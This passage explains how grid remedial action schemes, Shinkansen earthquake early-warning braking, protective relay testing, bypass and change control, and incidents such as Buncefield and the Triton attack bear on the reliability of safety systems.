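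Even a perfect record is weak evidence that a scheme is reliable, because most schemes seldom act. If a scheme has operated correctly in all ten of its emergencies, its chance of failure could still be as high as 26 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Pooling many schemes gives more data, but NERC describes each scheme as a unique, customized assembly, so an average may not apply to the next one. This is a good reason to base approval on simulated failures rather than past success.

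More recent studies report more about how many schemes exist than about how well they perform. Vaiman and colleagues counted more than 190 in WECC's area in 2013. Henneberg and Erwin reported 282 there as of April 2016, about half of the 552 in North America, though some of the increase may come from differences in counting. Malmer and colleagues surveyed the five Nordic national grid operators, regional operators and two companies. Few respondents calculated the probability of failure before adding a scheme, and only Denmark's operator, Energinet, said it compared costs with benefits.

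### Schemes in place of new lines

The scheme lets operators send 1,600 megawatts over the two lines. Without it, they would have to limit the flow to 1,000 megawatts so that either line could carry all of it if the other failed. The additional 600 megawatts would otherwise require another line. In 2007, Nordic grid operators recognized the use of such schemes to increase capacity in their common grid code.

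Critics object that the grid then depends on the scheme whenever the flow exceeds 1,000 megawatts. A third line would carry power without anyone needing to predict the emergency or program the response. Malmer and colleagues conclude that a scheme the grid relies on must be at least as reliable as the equipment that clears faults.

The schemes may also interfere with one another as their number grows. If two schemes detect the same line failure and each trips 600 megawatts, the grid loses 1,200 megawatts. A scheme that reconfigures the grid can also change the current that flows into a fault, which may disrupt the coordination of ordinary relays. The 282 schemes in WECC's area form 39,621 possible pairs. In most pairs, the schemes are too far apart to affect each other, but somebody has to establish which pairs can interact. For now, E.ON, a regional operator in Sweden, does not want any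 schemes in the meshed part of its grid because of the risk of unknown interactions.

Statnett, Norway's national grid operator, has hundreds of schemes and changes their settings about 2,000 times a year, often by arming or disarming them by hand. It worries about the growing complexity, and other operators worry about schemes that remain in place after the grid has changed. Staff may hesitate to remove a scheme that nobody fully understands, in case it still does something vital.

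Supporters reply that new lines are expensive and slow to build, while wind farms and new customers need connections now. In a narrow corridor, a second or third line may be physically impractical. Statnett considers its schemes necessary and wants to solve the problems of manual arming with more automation. For about ten years, Iceland's operator, Landsnet, has controlled equipment using precisely timed measurements from across its grid, and it reports great improvements. Such a scheme can measure the effect of its own action, so it needs less of the logic that event-based schemes spread across many substations. Most other Nordic operators remain cautious about these wide-area schemes, citing complexity, vulnerability and cybersecurity.

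The case for a scheme is strongest when it serves only until a planned line is ready, because the grid's dependence on it then has an end date. A permanent scheme needs to be studied repeatedly as the grid changes. The PRC-012-2 review covers interactions with other schemes, but its checklist does not include whether the owner should build a line instead. Malmer and colleagues recommend adding every existing and future scheme in the Nordic countries to the region's common grid model so that planners can study them together.

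## Stopping trains before an earthquake's strong shaking

Japan's high-speed railways brake trains based on a forecast of strong shaking, whereas relays and grid schemes respond to a fault or loss that has already happened. Instruments near an earthquake measure its first waves, and trains farther away start braking before the strong shaking reaches them. Trains brake so slowly that if they started only when the strong shaking arrived, they would have too little time to lose much speed.

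### Weak waves and strong waves

An earthquake sends two main kinds of wave through the ground. The primary or P wave travels faster and shakes the ground weakly, mostly up and down. The secondary or S wave is slower and stronger, and moves the ground from side to side. At speeds of roughly 6 and 3.5 kilometres per second, the P wave arrives 20 seconds before the S wave at 170 kilometres from the earthquake. At 16 kilometres, the gap is less than two seconds.

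Placing seismometers close to likely earthquakes gives more time to stop trains, because an electrical signal covers 170 kilometres almost instantly, much faster than the shaking. JR East, which runs the Tohoku Shinkansen and other lines in eastern Japan, had 81 seismometers along its tracks and 16 on the coasts in March 2011, according to its *Great East Japan Earthquake* (2011).

Each seismometer can raise the alarm in two ways. The faster one uses the P wave. Iwata, Korenaga and colleagues (2020), in *Improvemnet and Performance Evaluation of the Earthquake Early Warning Algorithm for Railways*, explain the steps. The seismometer estimates the distance from how quickly the first tremor grows, the direction from how the ground moves, and the magnitude from the distance and the strength of the tremor. It also checks that the vibration comes from an earthquake and not from a passing train.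 A formula then gives the area to alert:

log₁₀ Δ = 0.51M − 1.5

Here M is the magnitude, and Δ is the greatest distance in kilometres from the epicentre (the point on the surface above the earthquake's origin) at which damage is likely. The formula is based on the farthest distances at which past earthquakes damaged railways. It gives 36 kilometres for magnitude 6 and 117 for magnitude 7, so an error of one unit in the magnitude changes the distance more than threefold.

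The other trigger raises the alarm as soon as the acceleration measured by the seismometer passes a fixed threshold. On the coast in 2011 that threshold was 120 gal (120 centimetres per second squared), about an eighth of the acceleration of gravity. Shaking that strong usually comes with the S wave, so this trigger is slower, but it doesn't depend on the P-wave estimate and still works when that estimate is wrong.

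### From seismometer to brake

The alarm opens circuit breakers at the substations that feed the overhead wires. Equipment on each train detects the loss of power and applies the emergency brake, so the train needs no radio message. Many plant shutdowns also use a loss of power to trigger the safe action.

After a derailment in 2004, JR East developed a device that detects the power cut sooner, as its *Report on the Investigation of the Joetsu Shinkansen Derailment* (2008) explains. The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Railway Accident Investigation Report* (2013) puts the gain at about one second. On a train near Sendai in 2011, the new device issued the brake command 0.9 seconds before the older equipment did.

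Drivers can also brake, but they are usually reacting to the automatic system. During a 2022 earthquake, a driver saw on his display that the automatic brake had come on and the wire had lost voltage. He applied the emergency brake 0.8 seconds after the automatic system did.

### Which trigger fired on 11 March 2011

The warning system's event log and the Japan Transport Safety Board's report together give this sequence:

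| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:46:18.1 | The earthquake begins off Miyagi Prefecture |
| 14:46:38.9 | The seismometer on Kinkazan, an island off the coast, first detects it |
| 14:46:48.8 | The Japan Meteorological Agency issues a warning |
| 14:47:02.9 | The system sends its first signal to cut power, after Kinkazan exceeds 120 gal |
| About 14:47:04 | A test train near Sendai begins to brake |
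| About 14:47:05 | The S wave reaches Sendai |
| About 14:47:15 | Shaking at the test train passes 100 gal |
| About 14:47:18 | The test train derails at about 14 km/h |

The system took 24 seconds from first detection to first signal because the P-wave trigger did not fire. The Japan Transport Safety Board found that the Kinkazan seismometer had estimated the earthquake's position and size from the P wave, but the estimate was too low to trigger a power cut. The acceleration trigger fired instead, set off by shaking that the board attributes to the S wave.

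Popular accounts often credit a P-wave alarm with stopping the trains. JR East's 2011 account includes a diagram in which seismometers detect the P wave and cut the power before the S wave arrives. The Mineta Transportation Institute, drawing lessons for high-speed rail in California, also describes a P-wave alarm. Engineers intended the system to work this way, and in a smaller earthquake it might have.

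The earthquake's magnitude was hard to estimate early because the rupture was still growing. It reached magnitude 9.0 by breaking one section of the sea floor after another, over an area about 400 kilometres long and 200 wide, so the first seconds of the P wave reflected only the beginning. The test train was 172 kilometres from the epicentre, and by the formula above, an earthquake needs a magnitude of about 7.3 to threaten track at that distance. If the system had estimated the magnitude correctly from two seconds of data, the usual minimum at the time, it could have cut the power about 22 seconds sooner.

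The acceleration trigger still gave useful warning. Its first signal came 12 to 22 seconds before shaking along the affected track reached the level at which company rules require trains to stop. The seismometer had measured strong shaking on an island, but the trains were far inland, so cutting the power still relied on a forecast that strong shaking would reach them.

A member of the inspection staff on the test train received the Meteorological Agency's alert on his phone before the train received a warning, and he braced himself. JR East did not connect the agency's alerts to its Shinkansen system until October 2012.

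### How much speed the trains lost

For the two trains that slowed from about 270 to 100 km/h, Sawaji and colleagues give a figure of about 70 seconds, though their wording leaves unclear whether this was the braking time or the time left before the strongest shaking. If the trains braked for 70 seconds, their average deceleration was:

(270 − 100) ÷ 3.6 ÷ 70 = 0.67 m/s²

Kinetic energy is proportional to the square of speed, so a train slowed from 270 km/h to 100 km/h has (100 ÷ 270)², or 14 per cent, of its original kinetic energy.

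The test train slowed at an average of about 1.1 m/s² from 72 km/h, and the train in the 2022 earthquake at about 1.3 m/s² from 154 km/h. Both rates are higher than 0.67 m/s², but that figure is plausible because wheels grip the rails less well at high speed, which limits how hard a fast train can brake.

Most of the slowing happened after the warning time had run out. Sawaji and colleagues report that the brakes came on about 10 seconds before the shaking reached the level for stopping trains. Braking at 0.67 m/s², a train slows only from 270 to 246 km/h in that time and keeps 83 per cent of its kinetic energy. The trains were able to slow to about 100 km/h before the strongest shaking because this earthquake took so long to reach it. A correct P-wave estimate might have gained another 22 seconds, which could have brought them down to about 47 km/h by then.

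### The train that derailed near Sendai

JR East correctly reported no derailments among Shinkansen trains in service, since the train that derailed was on a test run without passengers. The ten-car train, carrying a driver and twelve inspection staff, was approaching Sendai station at 72 km/h when its brakes came on. It had slowed to about 14 km/h when the two front axles of the fourth car left the rails, and nobody was hurt.

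The viaduct under the train was undamaged but amplified the shaking. It naturally sways about 1.8 times a second, close to one of the frequencies in the earthquake, and its top moved nearly 14 centimetres sideways. The car rolled until a wheel flange climbed onto the rail. In the investigators' computer simulation, all four axles derailed, and they could not explain why only two did in the accident.

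Counts of the other trains also vary. The Japan Transport Safety Board counted 33 trains between Tokyo and Shin-Aomori, ten of them stopped at stations. The event log lists 27 trains, 19 of them running, and Sawaji and colleagues counted 19 in operation with passengers on board. The counts probably differ because of the stretches of line covered and how stationary trains were treated.

### When stopping early is not enough

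On 23 October 2004, a Joetsu Shinkansen train was running at about 204 km/h less than 10 kilometres from the epicentre of a magnitude 6.8 earthquake in Niigata Prefecture. JR East (2005) reports that the earthquake was detected at 17:56:03. The first axle derailed at 17:56:06, with the train still travelling at about 200 km/h. Full braking at 0.67 m/s² from the moment of detection would have slowed the train by only about 7 km/h in those three seconds.

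The shaking derailed eleven axles. The derailed wheels then broke the track, and eleven more axles came off. The train stopped about 1.8 kilometres past where it had been when the seismometer detected the earthquake. Parts under the cars had trapped the rails and kept the train roughly in line.

In 2022 the warning system worked as intended, but the train it stopped still derailed. According to the Japan Transport Safety Board's *鉄道事故調査報告書* (2024), a train with 75 passengers was slowing for a station south of Sendai on the night of 16 March when a magnitude 6.1 earthquake triggered the alarm. The train stopped from 154 km/h in 32 seconds. It had been standing for 74 seconds when a magnitude 7.4 earthquake began and derailed most of its wheels. Six passengers had minor injuries.

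| | 2004, Niigata | 2011, Sendai | 2022, south of Sendai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 6.8 | 9.0 | 7.4 |
| Speed when braking began | About 200 km/h | 72 km/h | 154 km/h |
| Speed at derailment | About 200 km/h | About 14 km/h | 0 |
| Axles derailed | 22 of 40 | 2 of 40 | 60 of 68 |

The stationary train had the largest share of derailed axles. Investigators' simulations suggest that its cars would have rocked in much the same way at a higher speed. Braking early does not reliably keep a train on the rails, but it greatly reduces the energy of any collision after a derailment. The board concluded that damage in 2022 was limited partly because the train had already stopped.

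### Holding a derailed train near the track

JR East's *福島県沖地震に関する対策の方向性について* (2023) lists early stopping as one of three defences, alongside strengthening structures and measures to limit how far a derailed train can stray. Strengthening matters because a train cannot stop in time if a bridge collapses just ahead of it. In the 2022 earthquake, viaduct columns that JR East had reinforced were undamaged, but some columns still awaiting reinforcement failed, causing a bridge girder to sink.

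After 2004, JR East fitted L-shaped guides beneath the axles. If a wheel leaves the rail, the guide catches the rail and limits how far the wheel moves sideways. The guide then pushes hard on the rail, so the company also developed stronger rail joints and devices that stop the rail from toppling. In 2011 a guide pulled one of the test train's derailed axles back towards the track.

The 2022 earthquake tested the guides far more severely. The Japan Transport Safety Board's *鉄道事故調査報告書 説明資料* (2024) concludes that they held 45 of the 54 derailed axles that had them. Six other axles had smaller brackets, meant mainly to carry other equipment, which held only three of them. One of the six was the train's first axle, which matters most because no car in front of it can hold it in line. JR East and JR Hokkaido, which owned part of the train, responded with a bracket that reaches as low as the guides.

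Investigators also put a full-size bogie, the frame that carries the wheels, on a shaking table. One side lifted by about 10 centimetres, but the wheels stayed on the track. When they repeated the test with the air springs deflated, the bogie derailed. Violent rocking probably deflated the springs in the real earthquake. The railways are now considering dampers that resist large sideways movements.

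JR Central, which runs the Tokaido Shinkansen from Tokyo to Osaka, is trying harder to prevent the derailment itself by laying guards along the track to keep the wheels on the rails. Its *Implementation of derailment and deviation countermeasures* (2024) reports that it had finished about 836 kilometres by the end of fiscal 2023 and expects to complete the line by fiscal 2028. Neither company promises complete protection. The Nation's *Tohoku Shinkansen possibly derailed by quake’s 2nd jolt* (2022) quotes a JR East vice president who called it "quite challenging to completely prevent a derailment".

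### The cost of a needless stop

A railway that stops its trains for an earthquake may have to inspect the line before they can run again. *A Risk-Benefit Analysis of the Seismic Early Warning System for High-Speed Railways* (2001) gives a typical delay of about two hours if staff inspect from a train, and several hours if they walk the line. A false alarm from passing traffic should cause a shorter delay, since other seismometers can quickly show that the ground has not moved.

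The alert formula causes some needless stops for the sake of dependability. It is based on the distance to the farthest damage in past earthquakes, and much of the track within that distance will be undamaged. A lower acceleration setting would give earlier warnings, but it would also stop trains for more earthquakes that do no damage.

Better estimates can reduce both kinds of error. In the system of 2011, a single station's estimate of the distance was typically wrong by a factor of about two. Iwata, Korenaga and colleagues ran the old method and an improved one on recordings of 195 earthquakes:

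| | Old method | Improved method |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the area needing an alarm that got one (mean) | 87% | 93% |
| Area alerted needlessly, relative to the area needing an alarm (median) | 1.42 | 0.19 |
| Shortest time from P wave to alarm | 2 s | 1 s |

With the old method, the area alerted needlessly was typically larger than the area that needed the alarm. The Shinkansen began adopting the improved method in 2018. The comparison used only real earthquakes recorded on a national research network, so it doesn't show how often trains or other traffic cause false alarms on a working railway. The improved method checks the frequency of a vibration as well as its size, which helps prevent these false alarms.

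Iwata, Moriwaki and Korenaga (2026), in *Evaluation of the Implementation Effect and the Transportation Impact*, report that earlier evaluations of new warning methods did not adequately cover the warnings a whole system would issue on a particular line. They built a simulator that replays recorded earthquakes through a chosen set of seismometers and settings. An operator can use it to compare the warning time gained with the disruption to trains before deciding on a new method.

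A milder action also makes false alarms less disruptive. In California, Bay Area Rapid Transit uses alerts from ShakeAlert, the US Geological Survey's warning system, to slow its trains automatically. A slowed train can speed up again soon after a false alert, so the operator can act on weaker evidence. Slowing suits ordinary urban trains because a train at 110 km/h has only about a sixth as much kinetic energy per tonne as one at 270 km/h. The Shinkansen method is less flexible because cutting the power signals every train in the section to stop.

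The 2022 derailment shows why a stop is hard to judge by its immediate result. The alarm for the magnitude 6.1 earthquake stopped the train, so it was not moving when it derailed two minutes later. If that earthquake had been the only one that night, the same stop would have delayed the passengers and might have seemed overcautious.

### Moving the sensors closer

After 2011, JR East added 30 seismometers in the Tokyo area and inland. JR East's *Strengthening Seismic Observation System* estimates that the warning at Tokyo station would come 4.5 seconds after the start of an earthquake under northern Tokyo Bay, instead of 6.5. For an earthquake on the Tachikawa Fault, west of the city, the time would fall from 6.5 seconds to 4. The gains are modest because warnings of nearby earthquakes already came within seconds.

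Offshore earthquakes leave more time for braking. Sawaji and colleagues describe a then-planned network of 150 seafloor observation points along the Japan Trench, where the region's largest earthquakes begin. Its designers expected warnings up to about 30 seconds earlier for earthquakes near the trench. Thirty more seconds of braking at 0.67 m/s² would slow a train by another 73 km/h. A sensor near the source can also measure strong shaking directly before it reaches the trains, so the railway depends less on estimating an earthquake's final size from its first two seconds.

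*Earthquake Early Warning for Shinkansen Utilizing Ocean Bottom Seismometer and its effect* (Suzuki, Miyakoshi and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for using seabed seismometers in the Shinkansen system. Engineers can't use the settings from land unchanged, because soft sediment on the sea floor can amplify shaking. An uncorrected reading would overestimate the earthquake's size and could stop trains needlessly. *Evaluation of Site Amplification Factors on the Seafloor* proposes a correction for each sensor's surroundings, based on earthquakes the seabed sensors have recorded.

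## Testing protection and controlling changes to it

Staff soon notice when a feed pump stops, but a trip valve that has seized open looks the same as a working one during normal operation. According to NERC's *PRC-005-7 Supplementary Reference and FAQ* (2023), relays generally don't show how well they perform until a fault occurs. Unless someone tests a protective device beforehand, staff first learn whether it works when an emergency requires it.

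Owners test protection before it enters service to find mistakes in its design and installation, and again at intervals to find parts that have worn out or drifted. Testing can itself leave the equipment unable to act, because technicians must disconnect, adjust and reconnect it. Owners therefore control who may change protection or switch it off.

### Simulated faults and factory tests

Engineers first test a new type of relay in a laboratory. A computer calculates the voltages and currents that the relay would measure during a fault, and amplifiers reproduce them at the relay's terminals. Engineers can move the fault along the line, change its resistance or add the effects of a saturated current transformer. They also simulate heavy loads, power swings and faults on other lines, which should not trip the relay.

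Replaying recordings of real faults exposes the relay to distortions that a model may leave out. But the recording doesn't change when the relay trips, so the recorded current keeps flowing even if the relay trips early. In a closed-loop simulation, the trip signal opens a simulated breaker and the computer recalculates the rest of the grid. This lets engineers check what follows a trip, such as automatic reclosing onto a persistent fault.

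To test a plant's trip system, the supplier connects the logic solver to simulated sensors and valves at the factory. Testers feed it combinations of readings, then break a wire or remove a power supply to confirm that the system responds as specified. These tests can't reveal a wiring mistake at the plant or a valve too weak to close against the real pressure.

### Commissioning on site

Commissioning tests check that the installed equipment matches the design. The minimum tests listed in WECC's *Installing and Maintaining Protective Relay Systems* include checks of the ratio, polarity and connections of the current transformers that supply the relay.

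Technicians commonly test a relay by injecting current straight into it. The downstream overcurrent relay described earlier has a pickup of 400 amperes. Suppose its current transformer is meant to deliver 1 ampere for every 400 on the line. A technician injects 10 amperes, equivalent to 4,000 on the line, and the relay trips after 0.30 seconds, as it should.

But suppose an installer has connected the transformer for a ratio of 800 to 1. In a real 4,000-ampere fault, the relay receives only 5 amperes and takes 0.43 seconds to trip. The gap before the upstream relay trips shrinks from 0.30 to 0.17 seconds, and a fault of 700 amperes doesn't trip the downstream relay at all. The test didn't reveal the mistake because the injected current never passed through the transformer. Technicians can find the mistake by injecting current on the line side of the transformer, or by comparing the relay's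 readings with another meter once the line carries load.

Reversed polarity can make a differential relay trip a healthy line. If the current transformer at one end is connected backwards, 1,000 amperes of normal load produce a false difference of 2,000 amperes. The relay may leave the line in service while it is lightly loaded and trip it when demand rises.

NERC (2021) estimated from a sample of reports that 18 to 36 per cent of misoperations came from problems that commissioning should have detected. According to NERC's *Protection System Commissioning Program Review Project* (2022), the reviewers worked from owners' descriptions of each event and how they corrected it. Such descriptions are often open to interpretation, which may explain the wide range.

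The estimate led to a review of eight companies' commissioning programmes. The *FERC-NERC-Regional Entity Joint Review of Protection System Commissioning Programs* (2021) compared the companies' procedures with an IEEE guide. According to a NERC filing to FERC, IEEE had published the guide only in May 2017.

NERC's maintenance standard, PRC-005, does not require commissioning tests. It covers only faults that develop with age and use, on the assumption that the owner has already done those tests thoroughly. While considering an earlier version, FERC asked whether the standard should also ensure that new and modified equipment works properly, and whether owners recheck a relay's settings after a repair or new firmware. NERC replied that commissioning went beyond the standard's purpose. FERC approved that version in December 2013, and NERC committed to report on further work on commissioning.

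### Testing both ends of a line together

Some relays can't be fully tested from one end of the line, because they act on measurements or signals from the other end. For these, a crew at each end injects the currents that its relay would measure during the same simulated fault. The two crews must start at almost exactly the same time. On a 60-hertz line, a timing error of one millisecond would make 1,000 amperes of simulated normal load produce a false difference of about 375 amperes between the two ends, which could trip a sensitive relay.

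Before 1990, engineers found it hard to synchronize tests at the two ends. PAC World, a magazine for protection engineers, reports that some differential relays could synchronize them over their own communication link. The timing error was about one degree of the alternating-current cycle, or 46 microseconds at 60 hertz, which would reduce the false difference to about 17 amperes. Engineers generally had no such method for distance relays, but from 1993 GPS timing made synchronized tests of those relays practical too.

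### What a relay can check for itself

A modern relay continually checks its own processor, memory and power supply, and sends an alarm if it finds a fault. NERC's *Reliability Standard PRC-005-6* therefore allows owners to test monitored equipment less often. To qualify, a relay must have internal self-diagnosis, sample the current or voltage at least three times per cycle, and give an alarm if its power supply fails. Within 24 hours, the alarm must reach someone who can start a repair.

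| Component | Longest interval without monitoring | Longest interval with full monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Relay | 6 years | 12 years |
| Communication link | 4 months for a basic check, 6 years for performance | 12 years |
| Voltage and current sensors | 12 years | No periodic test |
| Wiring of the trip circuit | 12 years | No periodic test |
| Breaker trip coil | 6 years | 6 years |
| Path that carries the alarms | 12 years | No periodic test |

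The trip coil needs a test every six years, even if the owner monitors it well. Monitoring can show that the coil's circuit is intact, but the owner has to operate the breaker to confirm that the coil can open it. The intervals are in calendar years, so a relay tested in April 2008 did not need another test until the end of December 2014, nearly seven years later.

At the invented failure rate from the earlier plant example, one hidden failure in a million hours, a relay tested every six years would have a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of about 0.026. If self-monitoring promptly found 90 per cent of those failures, the PFD would be about 0.005, even if the relay were tested only every 12 years.

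Monitoring can't find every failure. NERC warns that manufacturers and users have not clearly documented what relays' self-checks cover, and that some critical parts of supposedly self-monitoring systems go unmonitored. Self-monitoring also doesn't check whether an engineer chose the right settings, so a relay with the wrong reach can run for years without triggering an alarm.

As with remedial action schemes, a correct trip in a real fault can count as a test of the parts that the records show working. If a distance relay trips for a fault halfway along the line, engineers can confirm from the records that its trip signal reached the breaker, but they learn little about whether zone 1 ends at 85 kilometres or 105.

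### How often to test

NERC's test intervals come partly from a survey and partly from a model. In the survey, utilities on average tested electromechanical relays every five years and unmonitored digital ones every seven. The model estimated how often a self-monitoring relay would be out of service because of a failure or a test. The best interval was about ten years, and nine or eleven made little difference.

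Testing more often made the modelled relays less available. An eight-hour test every year takes a relay out of service for about 0.09 per cent of the time, ten times as much as a test every ten years. If self-monitoring has already found most failures, the extra tests find too few to make up for the time out of service. The drafters changed the resulting test intervals to 6 and 12 years to fit normal maintenance outages, because FERC wanted firm maximum intervals without extensions.

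An owner with at least 60 similar components may set its own testing interval from its records, except for batteries. The interval must be short enough that tests find problems in no more than 4 per cent of the components tested. In NERC's example, a company tests 100 of its 1,000 components a year and finds three failures, so it extends the interval from 10 years to 20. The next year it tests 50 and again finds three failures. That is 6 per cent, so the company must shorten the interval, and it eventually settles on 12 years.

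Such small samples are a weak guide to the true failure rate. If that rate were exactly 4 per cent, a company testing 50 components a year would find three or more failures about one year in three.

A proposed revision of PRC-005 would clarify that the standard covers protective functions built into control equipment, such as generator voltage regulators, and would add newer kinds of battery. The first ballot closed in July 2023, according to NERC's *Project 2019-04 Modifications to PRC-005-6*. *NERC SPCWG Activities Report to ERCOT SPWG* (Ndusorouwa, 2026) says that the draft won 35 per cent approval and that the project had not advanced further by July 2026.

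### When a test misses some failures

The basic PFD formula assumes a perfect proof test. Suppose instead that a test finds a fraction c of the hidden failures, which engineers call its coverage. The failures it misses remain until someone replaces or fully overhauls the device, after a time T. The PFD is then:

PFD = cλτ / 2 + (1 − c)λT / 2

Here λ is the rate of hidden dangerous failures and τ the time between tests, as before. Take a device with one such failure in a million hours, a yearly test that finds 90 per cent of them, and a life of 12 years, or 105,120 hours:

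0.9 × 0.00438 + 0.1 × 0.05256 = 0.0092

A yearly test that found every failure would give a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.0044. Missing one failure in ten doubles the PFD, because a missed failure can last for years, while one that the test finds lasts six months on average.

| Share of failures found | Time between tests | PFD over 12 years |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 year | 0.0044 |
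| 99% | 1 year | 0.0049 |
| 90% | 1 year | 0.0092 |
| 90% | 6 months | 0.0072 |
| 90% | 1 month | 0.0056 |
| 70% | 1 year | 0.019 |

Even a monthly test with 90 per cent coverage gives a worse result than a yearly test with full coverage. The value also rises as the device ages, from about 0.004 in its first year to 0.014 in its last, which the average does not show. Replacing the device after six years would lower the average to 0.0066.

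To estimate coverage, engineers list the ways a device can fail and mark those that the test would reveal. In the Norwegian valve records described earlier, a test that checked only whether each valve eventually closed would have missed the slow and leaking valves and found 100 of the 266 hidden failures, a coverage of 38 per cent. Timing how long each valve took to close would have raised coverage to 95 per cent.

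### Errors that testing leaves behind

A test can also leave a working device unable to act. Before testing a relay, a technician usually opens a switch so that the trip signal doesn't reach the breaker. If the technician forgets to close it afterward, the relay will detect the next fault, but its signal won't reach the breaker. Technicians also short-circuit a current transformer's output while they work, because an open circuit there can produce a dangerous voltage. If they leave the short circuit in place, the relay measures no current.

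Suppose that after 1 test in 100, a technician leaves the device disabled until the next test. The device is then disabled about 1 per cent of the time, which raises the PFD of the single sensor from 0.0044 to about 0.014. Testing more often wouldn't reduce the added 0.01, because each test is another chance to make the same mistake. Having a second person check the switches before the crew leaves can help more than an extra test.

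Technicians can also load the right settings into the wrong relay. For example, substation B might have two identical relays, one for the 100-kilometre line to A and the other for the 60-kilometre line to C. Zone 1 should reach 85 kilometres on the long line and 51 on the short one. If a technician swaps the settings, the relay for the short line will trip immediately for faults up to 25 kilometres beyond C. To catch the swap, the technician must compare the loaded settings with the approved ones for that line.

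Testing can cause needless trips too, and the false trip in Chile in 2025 followed maintenance work. To show how owners should count failures, NERC describes a company that finds no hardware failures in six years of testing 1,000 relays of one type, but whose staff trip grid equipment by mistake 100 times. Human errors don't count towards the 4 per cent limit, so the company may test that type less often, which would also give its staff fewer chances to cause a trip.

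### The disabled switch at Buncefield

At the Buncefield fuel depot, a mistake involving a test lever left Tank 912 without automatic overfill protection. The tank had a gauge with alarms for the control room and an independent high-level switch, which was meant to sound a final alarm and close the valves on the incoming pipelines if the petrol rose too far.

The Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, by the British regulators who investigated the accident, explains how the switch worked. In normal use, the tank's floating lid would lift a weight and activate the switch. To test the switch, a technician raised a lever that activated it without the lid. A padlock was meant to hold the lever horizontal for normal use, because the switch could not detect a high level if the lever dropped any lower. The lower position was for testing switches that guarded against a low level, so it served no purpose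 on Tank 912.

The contractor that installed the switch in July 2004 seems to have thought the padlock was only meant to prevent tampering, and left it off. The manufacturer had not made the padlock's purpose clear, and nobody at the depot knew that the switch needed it. After the periodic tests, the lever stayed in the disabled position or was free to fall into it, so the switch could not be relied on to work even though staff had records of testing it.

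When the depot added the tank in the early 1980s, the tank's high-level switch could not be tested, according to the European Commission Joint Research Centre. The newer design made testing possible, but its lever created a new way to disable the switch. The depot should have formally reviewed the change in 2004 to identify how the new switch differed from the old one and what new steps the test procedure needed, but it did not.

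On the night of 10 December 2005, a pipeline was filling the tank with petrol. The gauge stuck at 03:05 the next morning, so its three alarms could not sound. The level kept rising, the high-level switch did not operate, and petrol began to overflow at about 05:37. More than 250,000 litres escaped before the vapour exploded soon after 06:01. The explosion injured more than 40 people, and the fire burned for five days.

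The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it and letting it settle, and they did not always record the fault. The depot had also kept Tank 912 in use from April to July 2004 while managers knew its switch was broken, and had run another busy petrol tank without a working switch for at least nine months. Outside auditors had confirmed that the depot had procedures but did not check whether staff followed them.

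In 2010 a court sentenced five companies. The Competent Authority lists fines of about £4.35 million and costs of £4.08 million, while HSE's *Buncefield response* puts the total at almost £10 million. The installer and the manufacturer each paid a fine of £1,000. The manufacturer later added a pin that stops the lever from dropping below horizontal, so the switch no longer depends on someone remembering to fit the padlock.

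### Permission to switch protection off

Staff sometimes have to disable protection, usually to test or repair it while the plant runs, which engineers call a bypass. IEC 61511 allows the process to continue during a bypass only if an analysis shows that substitute measures reduce the risk enough. The company must also set a time limit, authorize each bypass and log it.

The time limit matters because a fully bypassed trip is certain to fail. The reaction vessel described earlier needed a PFD of 0.005 or less, and the design with three sensors and two valves achieved 0.0022. That leaves 0.0028 for bypasses, or about one day a year. A bypass that staff forgot for a week would use up nearly seven years' allowance.

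A typical bypass permit lists the function being bypassed, the reason, the approver, the substitute measure and the expiry time. It also lists one person to restore the function and another to check it. If the work overruns, someone must approve an extension.

Any substitute for a trip that is out of service has to act fast enough. If the pressure rises slowly, a worker watching a separate pressure gauge and ready to close the feed valve might replace the trip for a few hours. On a vessel where an operator would have only 40 seconds to respond, the company can't rely on that worker and must either stop the reaction or work on one sensor at a time, leaving the rest of the trip in service.

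When one of three voting sensors is out of service, the designer can have the logic count it as a vote to trip. Either remaining sensor can then shut the plant down, which makes a needless trip more likely. If the logic instead ignores the missing sensor, both remaining sensors must vote to trip, and the sensor group's probability of failure on demand (PFD) rises from 0.00029 to about 0.0085. Leaving the group like this for 30 days would raise its average PFD for the year to about 0.001.

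A grid's system operator needs to know when protection is disabled because, as NERC points out, the operator may then decide to load the lines differently. In Miami in 2008, the operator did not know that protection was off and so had no reason to change the loading.

### Permission to change it

A permanent change can be harder to notice than a bypass. Suppose a supervisor raises the reaction vessel's trip limit to stop repeated needless shutdowns. The pressure now takes four minutes to reach the limit instead of three, and the vessel still bursts after five, so the sensors, logic and valves have one minute to act instead of two. The trip will pass every test against its new limit, so the change needs a review before anyone makes it.

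IEC 61511 requires the company to analyse how a proposed change affects safety, obtain approval, and return to the earliest step of the procedure that the change affects. For the raised limit, that step is the calculation of process safety time. Replacing a failed part with an identical one normally needs less review, but somebody has to confirm that the parts are identical.

Companies also restrict who can make changes. They may keep the logic solver in a locked cabinet, require a key before it accepts a new program, and let operators see the settings but not change them. At Buncefield, all control-room staff could change the gauge's alarm settings, though investigators found no sign that this contributed to the accident.

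The restrictions work only if the company knows which settings were approved. Some digital relays have hundreds or thousands of settings, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory found that incorrect settings are the leading cause of unnecessary line trips. A technician may change a setting to test one function, then forget to restore it. NERC advises owners to keep a strictly controlled database of settings and to compare it with the relay after any work that might have altered them.

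Another NERC standard, CIP-010, requires owners of the more important grid control equipment to record its approved firmware and software and to authorize changes to them. Texas RE, which enforces NERC's standards in Texas, lists 1 July 2028 as the effective date of a revised version, CIP-010-5.

### The attack on a Saudi plant's safety controllers

In 2017, intruders installed malicious software, now known as Triton, on the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. This was the first publicly known attack aimed at a safety instrumented system, although criminals and governments had attacked industrial control systems before. According to US prosecutors, the attackers wanted to be able to make the plant run unsafely while appearing to operate normally.

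The attack caused faults in the controllers in June and August. Both times, the controllers detected the fault and moved the plant to its safe state, so the attack caused spurious trips instead of disabling the protection. Nobody was hurt. Staff at first treated the June shutdown as an equipment failure, and investigators found the attackers' software only after the August trip.

In October 2020 the US Treasury sanctioned a Russian government research institute that it linked to the attack. In March 2022 the US Department of Justice made public charges against an employee of the institute. It also accused him of trying to break into a US company that ran similar plants. The charges remain allegations, because no court has tried him.

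Ordinary proof tests are designed to find worn parts and mistakes. A program that someone has deliberately altered may behave correctly during the test, so finding the change requires comparing the installed program with a protected copy of the approved one.

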